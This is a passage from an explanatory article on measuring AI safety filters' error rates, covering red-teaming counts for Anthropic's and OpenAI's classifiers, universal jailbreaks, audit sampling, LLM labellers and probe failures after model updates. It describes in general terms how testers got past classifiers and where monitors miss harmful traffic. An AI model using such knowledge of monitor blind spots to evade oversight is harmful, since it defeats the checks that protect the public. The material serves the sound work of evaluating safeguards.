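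The prompts also have to resemble those the filter will see in use. *Beyond AUROC* therefore has a second setting, which picks the threshold on one set of real users' prompts and checks it on another. Cunningham and colleagues show how much a filter's refusal rate can differ between a test set and actual use. They adjusted Anthropic's original pair of classifiers and the later exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the pair refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%, about half as much. This difference strengthens the case for the exchange classifier, which was harder to break even though it refused less.

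### What does a recall of 93.5% mean?

OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that its safeguards reached "an early 93.5% recall on key prompts" from red-teamers, the people OpenAI asks to try to make the safeguards fail. The red-teamers were working on six new tasks that OpenAI developed to prepare for future models, which might help someone create a novel biological threat.

The safeguards caught 93.5% of a selected group of prompts. How precisely this estimates the true recall depends on the number of prompts. The 95% interval would be 79% to 98% if the safeguards caught 29 of 31 prompts, and 89% to 96% if they caught 187 of 200. Both intervals apply only to prompts that similar red-teamers would write for similar tasks.

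How much protection such a recall gives also depends on how attackers work. Suppose the safeguards have a 6.5% chance of missing each prompt, independently of the others. An attacker who needs one answer and tries ten prompts has a 49% chance of getting at least one through, while an attacker who needs ten different answers and has one try at each has practically no chance of getting them all. OpenAI assumes the second case when it argues that a single miss is less worrying, because an attacker would need repeated help over many steps and would keep running into refusals and bans. But misses aren't independent. If one way of asking gets past the filter, it may work for all ten answers. Red-teamers therefore look for methods that work on many questions, which they call universal jailbreaks.

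The recall figures for OpenAI's real-time monitor, 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, come from a different test set. It contains borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators want the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that hasn't occurred in real use. The emphasis on difficult cases probably makes recall lower than it would be on typical harmful requests. On the other hand, the real conversations are ones that OpenAI already knew about. A type of misuse that has escaped both its filters and its investigators can be in the test set only if somebody imagined it. Nobody can say which of the two effects is larger, so the 80.6% isn't an estimate of the share of harmful cybersecurity requests that the monitor stops.

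OpenAI gives no false positive rate with these figures, and recall is hard to interpret without one, because a monitor that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%. The card says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that this can inconvenience harmless users. This increase could come from better detection, a lower threshold or a broader policy.

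### Red-teaming as a measurement

Red-teaming is the only one of these tests in which the inputs respond to the filter. It is also the hardest to interpret statistically.

Anthropic's best-known result, from 2025, is that its first constitutional classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. Sharma and colleagues, who give the second figure as less than 5%, used software to combine known techniques into attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest recall on their jailbreak dataset while keeping false positives on WildChat and OR-Bench below set limits. This means they tuned the thresholds on the test data, although a few thresholds can't be fitted very closely to thousands of attempts. A larger limitation is that the attempts were prepared in advance, so the software couldn't try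 something else after a block.

The people who attacked Anthropic's filters that year faced a different system from the one in the automated test, so the two results don't describe a single filter. In an estimated 4,720 hours, 183 active participants failed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that got all ten of their questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have released it. The filter in the automated test raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

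The success rate per attempt also depends on how good the attempts are. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the participants' prompts through a model that had not been trained to refuse, and only about 16% produced a harmful answer, probably because people had changed the meaning of the questions in disguising them. Training to refuse lowered this to 14%, and adding both classifiers lowered it by a further factor of 28, to 0.5%. Because most of the attempts would have failed without the classifiers, the 0.5% rate alone overstates how many attacks they stopped.

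#### Counting serious failures

For their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack four systems in turn. The researchers counted a serious failure when someone found a method that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

Such counts are small, so chance has a large effect on them. If failures occur independently at a constant rate and we expect λ of them, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of observing exactly k:

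P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

A 95% interval contains every λ that is reasonably compatible with the count. For one failure, the upper end is the λ at which at most one failure would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 5.57. The lower end is the λ at which at least one failure would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is λ = 0.025. Dividing both ends by the 198,000 attempts on the last system gives a range of 0.1 to 28 failures per million attempts.

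| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Probe followed by external classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The last system's failure rate is 73% lower than the first one's, but their intervals overlap from 10.0 to 28.1. Rates with overlapping intervals can still differ, and comparing them directly is a more sensitive test. The two systems had 14 failures in total, and the last one received 22% of the attempts. If both were equally easy to break, the last one would still have had one failure or none about 15% of the time. The evidence of improvement is somewhat stronger if we combine the three later systems, which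 all read the prompt and answer together. They had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts. If they were no harder to break than the first system, they would have had 8 or fewer of the four systems' 21 failures only 4.5% of the time. So the move away from separate classifiers probably helped, but we can't tell from these counts which of the later systems is best.

Even this doesn't account for differences between the four rounds. The researchers changed the questions and the rewards before testing the cascade, and the systems guarded different versions of Claude.

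#### Why a low failure rate doesn't bound future risk

A factory can estimate its share of faulty light bulbs by testing a random sample, but red-teamers' attempts aren't a random sample. People choose each attempt based on the last, so a thousand attempts by one person may amount to a few dozen variations on one idea. There are therefore far fewer than 198,000 independent trials, and the uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate.

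The failure rate also changes as soon as someone finds a way past the filter. A method that took a hundred thousand attempts to find may work nearly every time afterwards, until the company fixes the weakness. A rate of 5 per million, measured while attackers are still searching, doesn't show how often an attacker will succeed after finding such a method.

Future attackers may also be better than the testers. In 569,000 attempts, nobody in the bounty programme for the cascade found one method that got answers to all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model gives. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with considerable effort and automated tools. Sharma and colleagues had made the same point about their own participants, who were only some of the possible adversaries and had little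 reason to continue once their answers reached half the full detail, which was enough for the reward.

Once a developer has fixed a weakness that testers found, repeating the same attack shows whether the fix worked, but not how well the filter would stop a new attack. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one initially succeeded on 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity in every round of its tests, often within hours, although OpenAI made repairs between rounds. The institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

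The reverse happens when researchers build a test from an older system's failures. Suppose filters A and B each miss 10% of harmful prompts, independently. On a test set made up of the prompts A missed, A's recall is 0% and B's is 90%, although the two are equally good. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks from programs it had instructed to beat its past models. Running without filters, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the attempts in the high-risk biology group and GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3%. OpenAI points out that the selection explains the low score of Sol, the older model. Astra's score is more informative, because half of the prompts came from an attack program that hadn't supplied any of Astra's training data.

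#### Measuring effort instead

Red-teaming results still help measure how much time and skill an attack takes, just as people rate safes by how long they resist someone with tools. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and tries to make finding them slow and expensive.

By this measure, Anthropic's systems seem to have improved. On the first system, participants found four methods that got answers to all eight questions, and they reported taking 27 hours on average to find them. On the exchange classifier, participants found one such method, after 100 hours. They found none on the last system, and its only serious failure took 30 hours to find. That is longer than the fastest serious failure took on any of the other systems, although with only one failure this could be luck. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system, and the Poisson interval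 for one failure in that time runs from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000.

Thirty hours of work would deter most people who type a dangerous question into a chatbot on impulse, and it gives the company many blocked attempts to notice. But how long an attack takes depends on what the attackers know. The AI Security Institute could read OpenAI's exact policy wording and the monitor's reasoning, and it learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker has none of this and would presumably need longer. The figures of "within hours" for OpenAI and "30 hours" for Anthropic therefore don't show which company's filter is better, especially as one is about cybersecurity and the other about weapons of mass destruction.

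The effort needed to get past a filter also protects only against people who have to find a method themselves. If the person who spent 30 hours finding one publishes it, everyone else can copy it in a minute, and the protection then depends on how quickly the company finds out and repairs the filter.

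## How can errors be measured once a filter is in use?

To find out whether people are getting past a filter, a company has to search the messages the filter passed. Checking the messages it flagged is much easier. In the 10-million-message example, the filter flagged 10,949 messages, of which 950 were harmful. Reviewers who read a random 1,000 of the flagged messages would find about 87 harmful ones and could conclude that precision is between 7% and 11%.

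Recall also depends on the 50 misses, which are spread among 9,989,051 passed messages, or about 1 in 200,000. Reviewers would want to find at least 100 misses, because even a count that large has a random error of about 20% either way. Finding that many would take about 20 million reviews, twice as many as there are messages in the example.

A smaller sample will probably contain no misses at all, and that result is easy to misread. If a share p of the passed messages is harmful, the chance of finding none in n random reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

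(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 reviews without a miss, up to 3 in 10,000 passed messages could still be harmful, or about 3,000 misses in total. Since the filter caught 950 harmful messages, its recall could be as low as 950 / 3,950, or 24%. The true figure is 95%. But if the filter had missed 500 harmful messages instead of 50, its recall would be 66%, and reviewers checking 10,000 passed messages would still find no misses 61% of the time.

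Facebook had this problem with its rarest violations. For some policies, only 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 of the remaining posts broke the rules, according to *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021). Reviewers labelled about 1,000 posts per policy each day and on many days found no violation, so the company reported an upper limit on the violation rate instead of zero. It also pooled labels from several days, but never more than 30, because a longer window would have hidden sudden rises. Even 30,000 random reviews without a violation only rule out rates above 1 in 10,000.

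Bootstrapping, the usual way of calculating uncertainty, fails when the labels already collected include no violations. It draws new samples from those labels to see how much the estimate varies, so every new sample gives zero. Torabi and colleagues instead divided posts into bands by classifier score and added a fraction of an imaginary violation to each band. This keeps the estimate above zero, but with so few real violations, it depends partly on the size of that fraction.

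### Sampling by score

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on passed messages with high scores. In the next table, 40 of the filter's 50 misses are among the 100,000 passed messages with the highest scores. Reviewers read 10,000 messages from each group.

| Passed messages | Total | Misses | Chance of review | Misses found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100,000 | 40 | 1 in 10 | 4 |
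| All others | 9,889,051 | 10 | 1 in 989 | 0.01 |

Reviewers find four misses on average, compared with 0.1 in 20,000 purely random reviews. To correct for the uneven sampling, they divide each miss they find by the probability that they would review that message:

estimated misses = Σ yᵢ / qᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if reviewed message i is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and qᵢ is its chance of review. A miss from the first group counts as 10 messages, and a miss from the second counts as 989. This inverse-probability estimator is correct on average, since 4 × 10 + 0.01 × 989 is about 50. It stays correct on average even if the scores are poor, as long as every message has some chance of review.

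But no single sample gives the average estimate of 50. In 99 samples out of 100, reviewers find nothing in the second group and estimate about 40 misses in total. In the other one, they find a single low-scoring miss and estimate about 1,030. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a common compromise, used in a system that sorts content by quality. The system estimates its miss rate from audits of the items it passed automatically, and caps extreme weights. In this example, a cap of 100 would stop a low-scoring miss from dominating the estimate, but would also lower the average estimate from 50 to 41.

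Score-weighted sampling is worst at detecting the most worrying failure, where a filter gives low scores to a whole type of harmful message. If the second group contained 500 misses instead of 10, the filter's recall would be 64%. Reviewers would still find none of the 500 in 60% of samples, and would then typically estimate recall at about 96%. By the rule of three, the group could still contain nearly 3,000 misses when reviewers find none. The extra reviews of high-scoring messages therefore improve the estimate without raising the minimum recall that the operator can guarantee.

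### Estimating recall on real platforms

A version of this method could help platforms comply with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose reading that word as precision and recall. They calculate how many random posts a platform would have to label to estimate the share of violations among visible posts to within 20%:

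| Share of visible posts that break the rules | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 865 |
| 1% | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 |

To reduce the labeling needed, researchers can divide the visible posts into bins by classifier score and label a few posts from each. They use this pilot sample to decide where further labels would help most, which is usually in bins that mix harmful and harmless posts. The final estimate is the average of the bins' violation rates, weighted by the number of posts in each. A bad classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people assign the labels used in the estimate.

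Wei and colleagues tested the method on 1.7 million news comments with a deliberately crude filter, which removed comments containing any of ten words. The filter had an accuracy of nearly 95% but a recall of only 33%. The best versions of the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. That helps when violations are common, but when they are so rare that random sampling would require 20 million reviews, the method would still require about 10 million.

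Wei and colleagues then estimated recall, the share of personal attacks that moderators removed, in six Reddit forums. It ranged from 9.9% in a politics forum to 83.6% in a legal advice forum. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers couldn't read the removed comments and counted every removal as a personal attack. The legal forum removes many comments for being off topic, so its true recall may be far lower.

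The uncertainty also seems larger than the paper reports. It gives an interval of 9.2% to 10.7% for the politics forum, but 400 labels per forum are too few for an interval that narrow. The paper's formula for sample size implies a range of about 8% to 14%, though recall in that forum was low either way.

Bluesky is easier to study from outside because it publishes its moderation labels. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and 1,000 random posts. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels in the first set. They judged 27 of the random posts unsafe, and the service had labelled six of those, a recall of 22%. Because there were only 27 unsafe posts, the true recall could be anywhere from about 9% to 42%.

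The 83.7% needs the same kind of correction as a score-weighted sample. Singh and colleagues drew almost equal numbers of posts from nine categories, but pornography accounts for about 69% of the labelled posts. They agreed with every pornography label they checked, so weighting each category by how often Bluesky used it in 2025 raises the precision estimate to about 95%. The lower figure is still useful for someone whose post Bluesky labelled "rude", because the researchers agreed with only 51% of those labels. However, they read each post without the surrounding conversation, so some replies they considered harmless may have been rude in context.

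The recall figure also combines two different systems. Ten of the 27 unsafe posts were in categories, such as nudity, that Bluesky mostly labels automatically, and it had caught six of them. The other 17 were in categories that moderators label by hand, usually after a report, and Bluesky had caught none of those.

To learn why the automated system missed posts, Singh and colleagues searched for unlabelled images similar to those Bluesky had labelled. They found 36 unsafe posts that both Bluesky and a reconstruction of its published rules had let through. In 22 of them, a score used in the rules was fairly close to its threshold. In the other 14, none of those scores was close, but the classifier gave high scores for features that the rules ignore, such as cleavage. A sample weighted by the scores in the rules would rarely include these 14 posts. The similarity search is also limited, because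 it can only find unsafe images that resemble ones Bluesky has already labelled.

### Language models as labellers

Language models can label far more content than people can. Pinterest uses them every day to estimate what share of views goes to images and other posts that break a given policy (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The models cut labelling time by a factor of about 15 and cost by a factor of more than 10.

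Pinterest samples each post with a probability roughly proportional to its views times its risk score. It adds a small constant to the score so that even the lowest-scoring posts have some chance of selection. Depending on the policy, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times higher with this method than with sampling by views alone.

In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues tested how strongly a post's score should affect its chance of being sampled. Making the chance proportional to the score narrowed the uncertainty by about 46% compared with ignoring the score. Using the fourth power of the score instead made the uncertainty 2.9 times as wide, even though 20% of the sampled posts were then violations. A few low-scoring posts with very large weights dominated the estimate, like the single miss that represented 989 messages in the earlier example.

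Labelling errors become a serious problem when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless views as violations, about half of the violations it reports are false. Labelling more views won't help, because the number of false reports grows in proportion.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the true prevalence is π, a labeller with recall r and false positive rate f will report a prevalence of

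m = rπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (m − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a language model labels 0.3% of messages harmful, with a false positive rate of 0.2% and a recall of 90%. The true prevalence of harmful messages is then (0.3 − 0.2) / (90 − 0.2), or about 0.11%, little more than a third of the measured 0.3%. Out of 100,000 messages, about 111 are harmful. The model catches about 100 of them, but it also labels about 200 harmless messages harmful.

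The correction works only if the operator knows the labeller's error rates, and a small mistake in f changes the result much more than a large one in r. The results below are for a measured prevalence of 0.3%.

| Labeller's false positive rate | Labeller's recall | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 0.11% |
| 0.2% | 70% | 0.14% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.22% |
| 0.25% | 90% | 0.06% |
| 0.3% | 90% | 0% |

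To measure the labeller's false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points when that rate is 0.2%, the operator would need to test it on about 31,000 harmless messages. These should come from the same traffic as the main sample, because a labeller may make more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others. Dobi and colleagues therefore have people check a subsample drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample.

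Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards and applies the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example, the rate is two thirds of the measured prevalence. The company is also suspicious of sudden rises, since labelling errors tend to push the figure up when violations are rare. Before accepting that a rise is real, it relabels the same posts and sends the most influential ones to experts.

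The labeller can also change when the operator switches to a new model. On one Pinterest policy, individual models' recall ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it. A switch between two such models could be mistaken for a change in users' behaviour.

A language model could make it feasible to check 20 million passed messages, which would contain about 100 misses at the rate in the 10-million-message example, where there were 50. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the model would flag about 90 of the misses and 20,000 harmless messages, few enough for people to read them all. But the 90% recall was measured on harmful messages in general, and the model may recognise fewer of those that another classifier has already missed. If it recognises only 40% of them, reviewers will find 40 misses. Dividing by the assumed recall of 90%,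 they will estimate that there were 44, less than half the true number.

### Shadow deployment and the flag rate

A company can test a filter on real traffic without letting it block anything. In this arrangement, called shadow deployment, the filter classifies each message and the software records the decision, but the user's conversation continues as before. An older filter can stay active during the test. The new filter's mistakes therefore don't affect users, and reviewers can compare its decisions with the chatbot's actual answers. However, shadow deployment can't show how people will respond to the new filter, such as by rephrasing blocked requests, because it doesn't block any.

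Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow deployment to get the 0.05% figure for their final system in December 2025. This is a flag rate, which combines correct and mistaken flags:

flag rate = πR + (1 − π)F

The same flag rate can come from very different combinations of prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F. In each row of the next table, the filter flags 5,000 of 10 million queries, or 0.05%.

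| Harmful queries | Harmful queries flagged | Harmless queries flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,050 | 95% | 0.041% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 4,950 | 5% | 0.050% |
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 45% | 0.005% |

When harm is rare, the false positive rate can't be noticeably higher than the flag rate, so at most about 1 harmless query in 2,000 triggered this filter. The flag rate doesn't measure recall, because a broken filter that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero. A company has to review a sample of the flagged queries to estimate precision, then search the queries that passed for harmful ones the filter missed.

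Sharma and colleagues use "false-positive rate" for the share of Claude's traffic that their earlier filters refused, including the 44% refused by their prototype. Strictly, the term means the share of harmless requests that a filter refuses. At 44%, the two rates are practically the same, because nobody supposes that a large part of Claude's users were asking about weapons. At 0.05%, the distinction matters, because harmful requests could make up much of the refused traffic.

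Their later system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues present 0.05% as a large improvement on that. It probably is an improvement, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals. The 0.05% is a share of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. If conversations averaged five queries and each affected conversation had one refusal, 0.38% of conversations would be 0.076% of queries.

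Real traffic also differs from the public conversations that developers use to set thresholds. At thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, the separate prompt and answer classifiers flagged 0.073% of Anthropic's traffic, and the exchange classifier flagged 0.038%. Cunningham and colleagues' cascade of two external classifiers flagged 0.036%, after they had set its second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat on its own. A rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 flags in 10 million queries, but the three systems would have produced between 3,600 and 7,300.

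The exchange classifier's rate fell more than twice as far as that of the separate classifiers, so no single conversion factor would have corrected the prediction. The reason for the drop is unclear. WildChat may contain more harmful requests than Claude's traffic, or more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For a product aimed at chemists, the rate in use could well be higher than on WildChat, since Sharma and colleagues found that their filters had a more noticeable effect on harmless chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

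### What happens to messages that nobody checks

When a filter blocks messages, it removes some of the evidence about its own mistakes. If it blocks a prompt, the chatbot never writes an answer, so nobody learns whether that answer would have been harmful. A blocked post has no views, so a platform that measures harm by views has to guess how many people would have seen it. Nobody reviews most of the messages that pass, so their correct labels remain unknown.

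Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It can make a filter look far better than it is. Suppose reviewers read all 10,949 flagged messages in the example, and users report five of the 50 misses. The operator now knows of 955 harmful messages, of which the filter caught 950, so its recall seems to be 99.5% when it is 95%. A new filter trained on these labels would also learn very little about the kinds of harm the old one missed.

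An operator of a spam filter can measure some of its errors by letting through a small random share of flagged messages and observing what happens. An AI company can't reasonably do this with requests for help with a weapon. It could let the chatbot finish the answer without showing it to the user. The company would then see what the filter had blocked, but not what the user would have done with it.

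Reports and appeals can put limits on a filter's error rates, even though the people who file them aren't a random sample. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows how to calculate such a limit. If a platform removes a million posts automatically and takes down another 140,000 only after users report them, its recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. Any misses that nobody reported would make it lower. The calculation has to include every system that removes such posts, or the limit will be too low.

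Successful appeals similarly give a minimum number of wrongful removals, after subtracting posts that the platform restored for other reasons. In the appeals example in the fourth section, 16,000 of a million removals were wrong and later reversed, so at least 1.6% were wrong. The actual error rate was 10%, far above this minimum. Agarwal and colleagues stress that a lack of reports or appeals is not evidence of quality.

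In principle, an operator could estimate its filter's total misses from the overlap between two searches. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones they catch the second time. Suppose there are 50 misses, and an audit and user reports each find 20. If the two searches are independent, they will have about eight misses in common, and 20 × 20 / 8 gives the correct total of 50. But both are more likely to find the obvious cases, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. With 16 in common, the estimate would be 25. Agarwal and colleagues reject the method for wrongful removals because people are more likely to appeal an obvious mistake and auditors are more likely to recognise it.

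These limits are less useful for chatbots than for social media. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions and gets them has no reason to report the answer, and usually nobody else sees it.

### When nobody may read the messages

Methods that depend on human review work only if the company has kept the messages and its staff may read them. Some business customers have contracts that rule this out. *CorrectGuard* lists three such arrangements on major AI platforms: the provider stores nothing, its staff have no access, or it restricts human review.

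Deleting conversations also prevents a company from checking them for forms of misuse it discovers later. If it stores them, it can run an improved classifier on them and count how many cases the old one missed. Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement for business customers of Fable 5 allowed a month for this.

A sample of the messages that reviewers are allowed to read may not be representative, because customers with strict privacy terms can use a model very differently from the public. Suppose half of all harmful messages come from accounts that nobody is allowed to review, and the filter catches 95% of the other half. Its overall recall could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%, and a larger sample of the reviewable messages wouldn't narrow that range.

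*CorrectGuard* proposes using another model to estimate whether each of the filter's decisions is right. The researchers trained or instructed such evaluators on labelled examples from 12 public datasets and tested them on a thirteenth, repeating this for each dataset. The filter gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI, was right about 69% of the time, so an evaluator that always judged it right would have scored the same. The best evaluator, GPT-5.4 with instructions and ten examples, correctly judged 83% of the filter's decisions.

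In this version, the evaluator processes the text of the messages, but no person reads it. The researchers also tested a stricter version for cases where even software may not have the text. This version removes personal details, turns the message into 3,072 ones and zeros, and then randomly changes some of them to protect privacy. An evaluator that received only this code and the filter's decision did at most 3 percentage points better than always accepting the filter's decision, and for one of the three filters it did slightly worse.

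The evaluators are more useful for choosing which decisions to review than for measuring an error rate. One of them could select about 36% of the decisions made by a filter called Qwen3Guard, with only 10% of those selected being wrong, compared with about a third of all the filter's decisions. But the evaluators are too poorly calibrated, as the second section describes, to measure error rates of a fraction of a percent. Errors were also common in the test data. In the 10-million-message example, where there are only 50 misses, an evaluator that doubted 1% of the correctly passed messages would raise about 100,000 false doubts.

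Companies can also send prompts with known labels through the live filter. This doesn't require access to anyone's messages, and it quickly reveals software faults, such as the bug that let Anthropic's testers receive text after the filter had raised a flag. But it measures recall only on the prompts the company thought to send.

Another option is to have a language model label customers' messages before the company deletes them, and to keep only the totals. This gives a measured prevalence m for the Rogan-Gladen formula. The company would still need the labeller's recall and false positive rate on that traffic, and someone would have to read some of the messages to measure them.

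## Why do error rates change after release?

A company's measurement of its filter's recall could be accurate in January and wrong by June because users are sending different messages, the company has rewritten its policy, or engineers have updated the AI model behind the filter. Researchers call a difference between the data a classifier is tested on and the data it receives in use "distribution shift". Its effect on error rates depends on what has changed.

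| What changes | Example | Recall and false positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | People start pasting whole documents into a chatbot | can both change | can change |
| The prevalence | A wave of threats dies down after an election | stay the same | falls |
| What counts as harmful | A word becomes an insult, or a platform rewrites a rule | usually change | can change |

### Different inputs

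Recall is an average over all kinds of harmful messages, and the false positive rate is an average over all kinds of harmless ones. If the difficult kinds of each become more common, recall falls and the false positive rate rises, even though the filter and the policy haven't changed.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens that combined a harmful request with whole code repositories. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. It missed more of the long attacks because a request of 100 tokens contributes only about 0.01% of the average in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

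A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens had the opposite problem. It caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, because a longer text has more chances of containing a high-scoring token. The researchers selected a design that takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

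### Different prevalence

Suppose the number of harmful messages in the 10-million-message example falls from 1,000 to 100, but their kinds stay the same. Recall and the false positive rate don't change, but precision falls from 8.7% to 95 / 10,095, or 0.9%, as in the prevalence table in the second section. Reviewers must now read about 106 flagged messages to find a harmful one, instead of about 12. The operator may not notice at first, because the total number of flags falls by only 8%, from 10,949 to 10,095. The scores also lose their calibration, so a score that used to mean a 50% probability of harm now means about 9%.

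### A different idea of harm

The correct label for a message can change because language changes. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word "gammon", which means a kind of ham but also became a British political insult. A classifier that learned the word from older texts will tend to treat it as food.

In a test of 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Most of the decline was probably due to hateful posts becoming rarer, which lowers F1 even if the language in the posts stays the same. The scores of another model, FLAN-T5-small, show roughly how much rarer they became, because it apparently labelled every post harmless. Such a model has an F1 on harmless posts of 2h / (1 + h), where h is their share of the sample. FLAN-T5-small's scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 therefore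 imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. If GPT-4o's recall and false positive rate had stayed at their 2017 values, this alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.63.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence about the effect of new language. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined word of the same meaning, so the correct label should have stayed the same. GPT-4o's label changed for 9.4% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models had changes on more than 10%.

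A platform can also change the correct labels by rewriting its rules. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that experts had sorted into four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. A policy revision changed the labels of 10,000 of these posts. A fine-tuned model's average precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1% and its average recall from 76.6% to 65.6%, although the posts were the same.

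Precision doesn't always reveal such a change. Suppose a new rule makes another 1,000 of the 10 million messages harmful, and the filter flags none of them. Its recall falls from 95% to 47.5%, but it flags the same messages as before, and the same 950 are harmful. Reviewers who check only flagged messages will therefore find that precision is still 8.7%.

### When the underlying model is updated

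Error rates can also change because the filter itself changes. A probe is especially vulnerable to this because it uses another model's activations as its features. Engineers may replace that model with a new version without updating the probe or its threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this with 16 updates of public language models. For each update, they trained a probe on the old version, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probe and threshold to the new version. They repeated two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

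The first nine comparisons mostly involved turning a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine mostly involved updating models that already followed instructions, which is closer to what a company with a working chatbot would do. In those nine, the rate at least doubled in two, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within a factor of two in six.

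In the worst case, the update raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12% and recall from 40% to 79%, while the area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The area depends on the order of the scores, which the update left almost intact while moving many scores across the threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations is enough to raise the false positive rate from 1% to 15%. In the one case where the filter became more permissive, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and the area again hardly changed.

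An operator who checks only the ROC area after an update would therefore miss nearly all of these failures. Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many are flagged works much better. In 156 comparisons across different layers of the models, this method identified 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others.

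Some updates also damage the ranking, and a new threshold can't fix that. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that the ROC area fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method, but rarely after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* found similar losses, of roughly 0.08 to 0.10, after small updates that trained a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests.

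### Can software detect a shift?

Correct labels arrive late, if at all. On Bluesky, Singh and colleagues found that the median time between a post and the reversal of its label was 21 hours for self-harm labels but more than six weeks for spam labels. Operators therefore want to detect a shift without correct labels.

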